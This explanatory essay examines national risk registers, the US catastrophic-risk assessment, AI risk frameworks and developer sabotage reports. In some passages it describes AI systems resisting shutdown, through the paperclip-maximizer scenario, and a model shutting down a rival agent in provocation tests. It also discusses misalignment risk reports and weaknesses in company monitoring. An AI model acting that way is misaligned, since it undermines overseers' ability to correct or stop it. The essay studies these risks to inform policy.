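Suppose a dam has a 1 in 200 chance of failing each year, and its failure would kill 100 people. The chance of failure over five years is about 2.5%, which falls in the third of the five likelihood bands. On the impact bands Britain used in 2021, 100 deaths would also score 3, so the dam goes in the middle of the grid.

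The process can exclude extinction risks at almost every step. The worst version of a pandemic or a nuclear war is the sort of extreme that step 2 excludes, so a department may never estimate its likelihood. According to the document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, officials could also omit a risk if they lacked the evidence to assess it. The same document contains the cut-off of 1 in 100,000, which excludes risks based on probability alone.

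The short horizon leaves out dangers that are still growing. If a new technology can't cause a disaster in the next five years but has a 10% chance of causing one in the following twenty, a five-year assessment will put the risk at zero, even though those five years may be the best time to act.

A national focus can exclude even fairly likely events from a risk register. An eruption as large as that of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which could devastate harvests worldwide, has about a 1 in 625 chance of happening each year. That is 0.8% over five years, far above the British cut-off. But in a 2023 comparison of nine national assessments, Kevin Kohler found that the British and Swiss ones considered only eruptions that might affect those countries more directly. Norway's mentioned in one sentence that a large eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but left out the global consequences.

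### How the assumptions change the ranking

Boyd and Wilson, who had earlier counted mentions of existential risk in UN documents, examined national assessments in a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*. They made up six risks, labelled A to F, and ranked them by expected deaths. They then varied the assumed scenario (challenging or worst case), time period (one year or fifty), discount rate for future losses (0% or 3%), and decision rule. The ranking changed in seven of their eight analyses.

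For a simpler example, suppose floods cause two expected deaths a year, while a new technology causes none for twenty years and then four a year.

| Assumptions | Expected deaths from floods | Expected deaths from the technology |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | 0 |
| 50 years, no discounting | 100 | 120 |
| 50 years, discounted at 3% | 51 | 43 |

Floods rank first, then second, then first again, although neither danger has changed. The ranking also depends on which scenario the assessor chooses. The figure of two deaths a year could describe a flood that happens every ten years and kills 20 people. If the assessor instead chose a flood that happens once in 1,000 years and kills 5,000, the expected loss would be five deaths a year, and floods would rank first in all three rows. Someone who ranked dangers by their worst possible outcome, regardless of probability, would not use the table.

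Boyd and Wilson invented their six risks, so their result of seven out of eight is weak evidence of how often a real register would change. It does show that readers can learn little from a ranking unless they know the assumptions behind it. Governments seldom explain those assumptions or ask the public about them.

Two of the invented risks, B and D, fell in the same high-priority region of a matrix even though D had 20 times the expected deaths. The British bands allow gaps of this size. One likelihood band runs from 5% to 25%, and one of the 2021 impact bands ran from 201 to 1,000 deaths, so expected deaths in the cell where they meet could range from about 10 to 250.

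Boyd and Wilson then looked at real existential risks, counting only people now alive and only the next year. Several of these risks still appeared to have higher expected deaths than anything national assessments commonly include. The sum is short. Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen this century works out at about 1 in 3,000 a year. For Britain, with about 69 million people, that gives

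$$69{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{3{,}000} = 23{,}000 \text{ expected deaths a year}$$

For comparison, the 2026 register includes a cyber attack on data centres. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives its likelihood as 5% to 25% and its toll as up to 200 deaths. The government assesses the likelihood of attacks over two years, so that is at most 50 expected deaths, or 25 a year. Even if Ord's estimate is a thousand times too high, extinction by engineered pathogen would be about as large a risk to living Britons as this cyber attack. If it is a million times too high, the risk would be negligible. Assessors can't judge which is closer to the truth if they never consider the danger.

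Boyd and Wilson accept that these probabilities are highly uncertain, but point out that many existing entries are uncertain too. Switzerland, for example, put the annual chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020. Boyd and Wilson would prefer to drop the matrix and rank dangers by expected loss, after public debate about the scenarios, the period and the discount rate. A ranked list would make the assumptions easier to challenge, though a single figure for each danger could look more precise than it is.

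The European Commission proposes a less ambitious remedy. It recommends that countries assess any risk, however rare, whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of national income, and ideally look 25 to 35 years ahead. This rule would cover every global catastrophe because it selects risks by the size of the loss. Kohler's comparison suggests that governments have mostly not followed it.

### Britain and the influenza scenario

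Sam Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told a House of Lords inquiry in February 2021 that the UK's 2017 risk register had covered new infectious diseases other than influenza but expected one to cause only "up to 100 fatalities". By the time the Lords reported that December, more than 140,000 people in the UK had died of Covid-19, according to Professional Security's *Pandemic risk report*.

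Hilton, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, drew on a dozen interviews with current and former civil servants. They had thought the 2017 estimates were justifiable given the evidence available. Hilton disagreed, because academic papers and surveys from that time warned that other kinds of pandemic could kill millions. The assessors had relied too much on recent events. They had added volcanic ash to the list only after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011 grounded flights, despite good evidence of a much worse eruption in the 1780s.

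The influenza scenario left out the most extreme case because planners did not know how to cope with it, whatever its probability. In 2011 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that the true worst case was bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those infected. If half the British population caught it, about 20 million people would die. Ferguson said that planners had considered this case "almost unpreparable for" and had used the 1918 influenza as their model because planning for it was reasonable for the health service, including in cost.

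Choosing a manageable scenario is sensible when deciding how many hospital beds to buy. But officials also used the scenarios to compare the sizes of different risks, and Hilton argued that they were misleading for that purpose. A minister who saw pandemic influenza on the matrix might assume that the pandemic the government was willing to plan for was the worst that could happen.

The impact scale made this worse because it stopped at 5. Hilton calculated that if the bands for deaths had continued in the same pattern, each ending at about five times the previous one, Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8. The death of everyone in Britain would have scored 11.

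Hilton still thought Britain's process was better than most. The Lords committee was harsher, calling the system "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it", according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber attacks and severe space weather among extreme risks faced by UK*. It wanted the government to put less effort into forecasting particular risks and more into general preparedness, under a new chief risk officer.

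The public inquiry into Covid-19 reached a similar verdict on the planning in its first report, in July 2024. It found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario, and it recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. Relying on a single scenario is a problem for other risks too, because if the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, most of the expected loss may come from outcomes the scenario leaves out.

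### The British register in 2026

The government has fixed some of this. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges that the pandemic scenario was based on influenza, and says that assessors now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. The register covers "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. In 2019 officials shortened the period over which they assess all risks to two years, but they have since restored it to five for accidents and natural hazards.

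The 2026 register contains 95 risks, including eight that are variants of others. The newest entries include election interference, a cyber attack on the water supply and a serious breakdown of the criminal justice system. The definition of a reasonable worst case still excludes the extremes, and the impact scale still stops at 5.

One entry, the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, describes a danger that could become a global catastrophe. It covers a state that wrongly believes an attack is coming and launches its own weapons first. The 2026 matrix gives this the second-highest impact score, below the score for a national power cut or the loss of drinking water. The score mainly measures effects inside Britain, even when the event happens abroad. Most of the deaths from hunger that Xia and colleagues estimated for a war between India and Pakistan would therefore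 not count towards it, and a score below the maximum suggests that the scenario doesn't include a famine in Britain either.

The UK government now assesses "chronic" risks, which gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, separately from the sudden emergencies on its risk register. Chronic risks include artificial intelligence, climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and the government covers them in a Chronic Risks Analysis, first published in July 2025. Departments must also explain how chronic risks affect the emergencies on the register, so AI appears there mainly as something that makes cyber attacks faster and easier. After the government removed chronic risks from the register in 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the new process for assessing them should include extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead.

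A sudden loss of control over AI fits neither category well, because it would not be gradual and is hard to describe as a single event with a known chance over five years. Yet the government takes the possibility seriously elsewhere. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the state's own AI Security Institute believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute was not certain of this, and the register's rules tend to exclude dangers with that kind of uncertainty.

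Two weeks before Burnham spoke, another Lords committee reported that plans dealt with emergencies one at a time and neglected crises that happen together or trigger one another (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). The committee asked for a cabinet minister for resilience and a chief resilience officer, five years after the earlier committee had asked for a chief risk officer. Its chairwoman gave the example of a cyber attack that causes a power cut, then stops transport, then empties the shops (The National, 2026, *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*). Planning for such chains would also help in a global catastrophe, although the committee's main concern was Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers and a few large retailers.

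### What the US Congress asked for

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which avoids several of the rules that keep extinction off national registers. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent collapse with survivors falls under the broader heading of global catastrophic risk. The homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen other parts of government and report to Congress every ten years. The report has to include:

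- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately;
- the same for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible";
- a full list of possible threats, even those with a very low likelihood;
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years;
- an explanation of whatever prevents a better assessment.

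The US assessment covers a 30-year period, six times as long as the longest British one. Its list of threats has no probability cut-off, and its definitions include harm to the whole world. Officials must explain any lack of evidence and can no longer leave a threat out because of it.

The act also requires officials to add an annex to each of the main federal emergency plans. The annex must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, including one that destroyed several kinds of critical infrastructure or disabled them for a long time.

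### RAND's six assessments

The Department of Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for it. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The people they thanked for advice included Jason Matheny, who in 2007 had estimated the cost of preventing human extinction.

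In their summary, the researchers consider deaths, illness, damage to ecosystems, unstable societies, economic losses and "reduced human capabilities", and for AI they add human disempowerment. The assessment can therefore include a disaster that leaves most people alive but unable to run a modern society. However, the six risks are harder to compare because the researchers did not convert the different kinds of harm into a common unit.

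| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Craters and astronomical surveys | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur, limited on timing and global effects | Steady or falling |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
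| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Too uncertain to say by how much it will change |

Only the two natural dangers have a frequency that readers can convert to a chance over the law's 30-year period. That chance is about 1 in 500 for a supereruption and about 1 in 330,000 for the asteroid. These are the chances of the event itself, which most people might survive in either case. On these figures, a supereruption would easily pass the British probability cut-off, but the asteroid would not.

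The researchers mostly declined to estimate probabilities for the dangers that people create, and they headed one section of their report "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Leaders' decisions can quickly change the risk of nuclear war, for example. The National Academies had given much the same reason a year earlier for doubting the value of a single overall figure. The numbers are firmest for dangers with good records, which are also the dangers least likely to grow.

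The summary's most severe assessment is of nuclear war. Willis and colleagues wrote that it could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, destroy hundreds of trillions of dollars of value, and even cause extinction through severe ecological damage. The famine estimates from Xia and colleagues support the figure of billions of deaths but not the claim about extinction.

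In the researchers' assessment, AI can make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse. It can also cause harm of its own by destabilising governments, economies and infrastructure or by leaving people without control. The likelihood depends on decisions people have yet to make about safety and use. The researchers still listed ways to reduce the risk, including human oversight of important decisions, the ability to withdraw a harmful system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist.

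However, their entry for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe is "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the assessment. If AI mainly makes wars and pandemics more likely, the food stockpiles and faster vaccines that the same table recommends for those dangers would help whether or not AI was involved.

### Criticism and use of the American report

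Roger Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, called the report well done and an excellent starting point. He highlighted its finding that climate change was dangerous locally and regionally but did not threaten humanity's existence. Willis and colleagues had tested climate change against the threshold from *Climate Endgame*, a loss of 25% of the population, and found no published study that suggested a single event of that size. They also saw no evidence that climate change would cause such a loss indirectly, such as through a collapse of the world's food supply, and did not think that losses over a whole century would reach the threshold.

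This is a reasonable summary of the literature, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself. Kemp and colleagues had complained that hardly anyone studied how climate damage could lead to famine and social breakdown, so one would expect a lack of studies reporting such an outcome whether or not it could happen. Willis and colleagues were more careful about AI, treating a lack of evidence as a reason for uncertainty. They also left some doubt about climate, since they thought warming above 4°C could be catastrophic.

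Another weakness is that Willis and colleagues gave no combined figure in their summary, only the judgement that the overall risk had been rising and would probably continue to rise. The law calls for an estimate of all the risks combined, and the phrase "where reasonably feasible and credible" applies only to the individual threats. An honest combined estimate would have had a very wide range, because the estimates for nuclear war alone run from almost nothing to more than 80%. But Congress could still have learned from it whether the risk over 30 years was closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, or that experts could not agree even on that.

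They recommended that the United States and other countries make such assessments a regular part of risk management, fund more research, and talk more with one another. They also advised governments to develop plans when an assessment had "adequate evidence" behind it. Following that advice alone would postpone planning for AI and engineered pathogens, the dangers with the least evidence. They partly made up for this by separately recommending that governments adapt their planning to uncertainties that research can't resolve.

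The department published the report at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline for reporting to Congress. Its opening pages include a disclaimer that the results do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion or policy. The law's assessment provisions require officials to study and report on the risk, but do not set a level of risk at which an agency must act to reduce it.

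On AI, the present administration has moved away from the advice to expand international cooperation. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and wrote in September 2026 that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next assessment is not due until December 2033 under the ten-year cycle.

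## AI risk frameworks: present harms and loss of control

Governments have struggled to fit AI into the same risk lists as floods and power cuts, but AI also has its own risk frameworks. Many of these began with harms that people could already observe, such as biased decisions and leaked personal data. They left out loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Some newer frameworks include it, though few include estimates of its likelihood or severity.

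### What the main frameworks leave out

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), mostly researchers at the AI company DeepMind, published an early and heavily cited framework in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, unhealthy reliance on chatbots, and economic or environmental harm. They labelled each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", so the framework included harms that had not yet happened. But they excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away or on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For those they referred readers to the separate literature on existential risk.

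Leaving more distant dangers to other work was sensible for a report on the language models of 2021, and Weidinger and colleagues called their list a snapshot that would need updating. But a danger that was several years away in 2021 may have arrived by 2026, and people who still use the original list won't find it there.

In January 2023 the US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide with no fixed list of dangers. Under the framework, development should stop safely if catastrophic risks are present, but each organisation decides how much risk to accept. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists risks, including help with making weapons. The profile covers only risks that already had empirical evidence, and explicitly leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

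The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and names four dangers that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Everyday discrimination is not one of the four because the AI Act defines systemic risk as dangers specific to the most advanced models that could spread widely through the European market. The code requires developers to set their own limits on acceptable risk, but not to estimate the chance of extinction.

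The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises the evidence for governments and sets no rules. Its second edition, from February 2026, discusses loss of control alongside misuse, unreliable systems and effects on jobs. It found that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

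### Counting what 74 frameworks cover

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected as many AI risk frameworks as they could find to see what such frameworks generally cover. The March 2026 version of their database contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 categories. The table shows seven of these categories.

| Kind of risk | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all risks listed |
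|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% |
| Cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 49% | 7% |
| Loss of human agency | 34% | 3% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| Harm from AI systems interacting | 7% | 3% |

About half of the documents therefore mention AI with conflicting goals, the category closest to loss of control. But the categories are broad, so a document's inclusion in one is weak evidence that it considers a disaster on the scale of extinction. For example, the paper by Weidinger and colleagues counts towards the category for weapons and mass harm, although it excluded superintelligence. The typical framework covers only eight of the 24 categories. NIST's 2024 profile covers ten, but not conflicting goals.

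The researchers started with a later version of the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues and tried to fit every risk into it. Many did not fit, so they added a seventh area for the safety and failures of AI systems, which now holds 26% of all the risks, more than any other area. Some are ordinary failures, such as a medical system that gives unreliable advice, but others involve AI whose goals conflict with human goals. The earlier taxonomy was a list of social harms, so it had no suitable place for these dangers, however probable they were.

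The repository lists these risks, but Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each one was, or how the risks affected one another. If the estimated chance of losing control of AI rose a thousandfold, the entries for that risk would stay the same. The database is useful as a checklist, but governments can't use it to decide what to do first.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

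People who want to leave existential risk out of AI policy usually argue that the evidence is speculative and that the subject distracts from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords also thought fears about human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out catastrophe.

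The complaint about evidence is partly right, since nobody has observed a global loss of control and some of the best-known scenarios are thought experiments. But weak evidence only makes the probability uncertain; it doesn't show that the probability is low. If a framework includes only harms that have already occurred, it will include an irreversible one too late. NIST's rule is reasonable for deciding which problems a company should fix this year, but it is a poor way to decide which dangers deserve research.

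The complaint about distraction is a causal claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of it into two steps: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and this reduces efforts against present harms. The article questions both steps. The success of ChatGPT could explain the investment as well as the growing fear of extinction, and more investment need not mean less work on bias. These alternatives are plausible, but they don't measure whether anyone is distracted.

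Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

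Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If existential headlines distract people, those who read them should worry less about immediate harms than the control group. The table shows the differences between the two groups, with p-values adjusted for the large number of tests in the last column. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

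| Judgement about immediate harms | Study | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

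Only one of the seven differences is in the direction that distraction would produce. It just missed statistical significance and did not appear in the larger third study. That study's result for impact makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. The headlines did make participants think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in the third study still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and expected both to have about equally large impacts.

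These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterwards, but much weaker evidence about governments and funders. A reader can worry about both, but if an agency spends £2 million of its £10 million AI research budget on loss of control, it has £2 million less for everything else, unless its budget grows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulation. Researchers could study this by tracking budgets and staff over several years.

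Some campaigners worry, by contrast, that warnings about extinction achieve too little. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. That may be good advice for a campaign, but a risk framework needs another way to choose which risks to cover, because the most persuasive danger is not necessarily the largest.

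### Borrowing from safety engineering

Other researchers have tried to make existential risk from AI less speculative by applying methods that engineers already use. In 2022 two computer scientists proposed this in detail. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, started with the familiar division into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and added people's ability to cope:

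$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\text{hazard} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{vulnerability}}{\text{ability to cope}}$$

They meant this as a guide to thinking, since nobody has units for most of these quantities, and they matched each of the three familiar parts to a kind of AI research:

- Alignment research reduces the hazard by making systems less likely to be dishonest or seek power.
- Monitoring reduces exposure by finding dangerous behaviour early.
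- Robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations.

Their main example of monitoring is anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour. It can warn an operator or trigger a safe shutdown before a small fault grows.

The ability to cope is the weakest part of the formula. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that this ability could be zero if people lost control of a powerful system, and concluded that the risk would then be limitless. But limitless risks can't be ranked against each other, just as infinite losses can't be in cost-benefit analysis, so the formula is more useful for finding things to improve than for ranking risks.

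They also borrowed a measure of reliability. A system that works with probability $p$ has $k$ "nines", where

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A 90% chance of success is one nine of reliability, and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer. For ordinary products, there is a cutoff beyond which more reliability isn't worth the money. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that existential risk does not have this cutoff, because a tenfold cut in the risk makes civilisation last ten times longer on average.

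Their argument depends on the lower risk lasting. If the annual chance of extinction is 1 in 100, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. At 1 in 1,000 the chance is 90%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 99%. Further tenfold reductions in risk are therefore worth much less to people who care mainly about this century. They matter more to people who also care about the distant future, but only if later generations keep the risk just as low, an assumption that David Thorstad has questioned.

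The more practical advice comes from systems safety, the study of how whole organisations cause or prevent accidents. Investigators once looked for a single root cause, such as a broken valve. Modern analysts also ask why nobody replaced the valve, and the answer may be a rushed schedule or a habit of ignoring alarms. Hendrycks and Mazeika applied this approach to AI developers, who may cut corners on safety because of competition.

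Suppose a company has three independent safeguards, each of which misses 1 in 10 dangerous faults. All three will miss the same fault only once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose that in 1 case in 100, the company skips all three because it is rushing to release a model. The overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Adding a fourth safeguard would barely reduce it, because staff would skip that one too. A better remedy is to give someone the authority to delay the release.

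Hendrycks and Mazeika also wanted safety researchers to check whether their work makes AI more capable. A more accurate image classifier usually detects anomalies better, so an improvement in anomaly detection may come entirely from greater general capability. They recommended measuring both safety and general capability, and preferring methods that improve safety without making the system much more capable.

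These methods don't require an estimate of the chance of extinction, so they are easier to adopt than most proposals in this field. But their record in other industries is less reassuring than it looks, because aviation and chemical engineers improved their methods partly by investigating accidents, and nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. Smaller AI failures can provide some of the missing experience if they resemble the worst ones.

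### Sudden takeover or slow collapse

People usually picture loss of control as a sudden disaster, which partly explains why it seems so remote from present harms. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had worked on the DeepMind taxonomy, argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe gradually. Kasirzadeh calls the sudden kind "decisive" and the gradual kind "accumulative".

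Her example of a decisive catastrophe is the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous. People tell a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so the system takes control of factories and power supplies and prevents anyone from turning it off. Eventually this single system, without any malice, uses up everything that people need to live.

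Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. AI has spread convincing fakes, made cyber attacks easier, expanded surveillance, and put many people out of work. Each problem seems survivable. Then an AI-driven attack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot or ignore instructions. Governments can't cooperate on repairs, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation never recovers.

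A framework that assesses problems separately could miss their combined effect. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that five problems each reduce a country's capacity to handle emergencies by a fifth. An assessor who studies each problem alone will find that 80% of the capacity remains, but together they leave 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Kasirzadeh complains that separate frameworks for social harms and catastrophes leave such combinations unexamined. The UN's hazard list has a similar gap. It omits AI, partly because AI acts through other hazards.

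*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh described a separate route to catastrophe and the oversight it requires. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants regulators in many sectors to share data, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses that could bring down several banks.

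One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points out how quickly Covid-19 disrupted trade and daily life everywhere. She explains why a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from Covid-19. The step from a global crisis to an irreversible one would make the risk existential, but it is the least developed part of her scenario.

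Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh acknowledges the complexity and calls for simulations, early warning signs and critical thresholds. She does not propose values for the thresholds, so a regulator could start collecting data now but would not know when to act on it.

If she is right, the dispute over distraction matters much less, because protecting elections from fakes or power grids from hackers would also reduce existential risk. But the overlap is only partial, since better rules on surveillance would do little to stop a superintelligent system with the wrong goal, and people who have lost their jobs would gain little from research on such a system.

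### Developers assess their own models

By 2026, AI developers were producing some of the most detailed work on catastrophic misalignment, meaning disasters caused by AI that acts against its developers' intentions. In July 2025, two non-profits had given leading AI companies low grades for how well they identified and prepared for catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scored highest in both assessments, with a C+ in one and 35 out of 100 in the other, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025).

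In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. The independent evaluator METR saw drafts with and without redactions and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day.

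Such reports have since become regular. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's current policy calls for one every three to six months, covering the dangers considered, the evidence and the safeguards. He describes the policy as a plan that the company can change at any time. In March METR (2026) reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it reviewed another on the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a trial assessment of their internal AI agents, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

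In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reported. One reason was the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 in tests designed to provoke misconduct. When several AI agents had to compete for resources, for example, the model shut down a rival. Anthropic's report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not assess job losses or ordinary false information, so it omits much of what Weidinger and colleagues covered five years earlier.

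METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* likewise concluded that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

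A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion that a risk is low while distrusting the method behind it. Suppose the reviewer initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the company's method correctly reports a low risk in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If the method also reports a low risk in 60% of high-risk cases, a report of low risk reduces the reviewer's estimate only to about 14%. If it makes that mistake in just 5% of high-risk cases, the estimate falls to about 1%. The reviewer may believe the risk is low either way, but only the more accurate method provides much of the reason for that belief.

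METR's reason for agreeing could also soon stop holding. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At that pace, an assessment that relies on AI having limited capabilities needs frequent updates and will eventually need to rely on other evidence.

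Outsiders may also struggle to check that evidence. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions in November. In the October review, examples withheld from the public led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so readers of the public report could have come away more reassured than the reviewers.

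## Expert estimates and the forecasting tournament

Words such as "low", which Anthropic uses for the risk from its models, can mean 1 in 10 to one reader and 1 in 10,000 to another. A number would be clearer, but many researchers doubt that anyone can give a meaningful one for extinction. Willis and colleagues declined to give one for AI in their assessment for the US government.

If a probability is a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick held, anyone can state one, but it is hard to find a method that produces beliefs worth acting on.

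### How researchers have judged the methods

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel thought no published estimate of extinction risk used a rigorous method, so they compared seven possible methods in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013). They considered how much effort each method requires from the people who supply the probabilities and those who run the study. They also considered whether it can represent extinction, use scientific estimates of the events that could lead to it, and show its inputs and outputs openly, and whether it has produced accurate results in other fields. Their other criteria were whether academics would accept the method, policymakers would find it useful, and non-experts could understand it. They recommended using several methods together.

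In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated the methods researchers had used on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. The table gives their ratings for six of the ten methods.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
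|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

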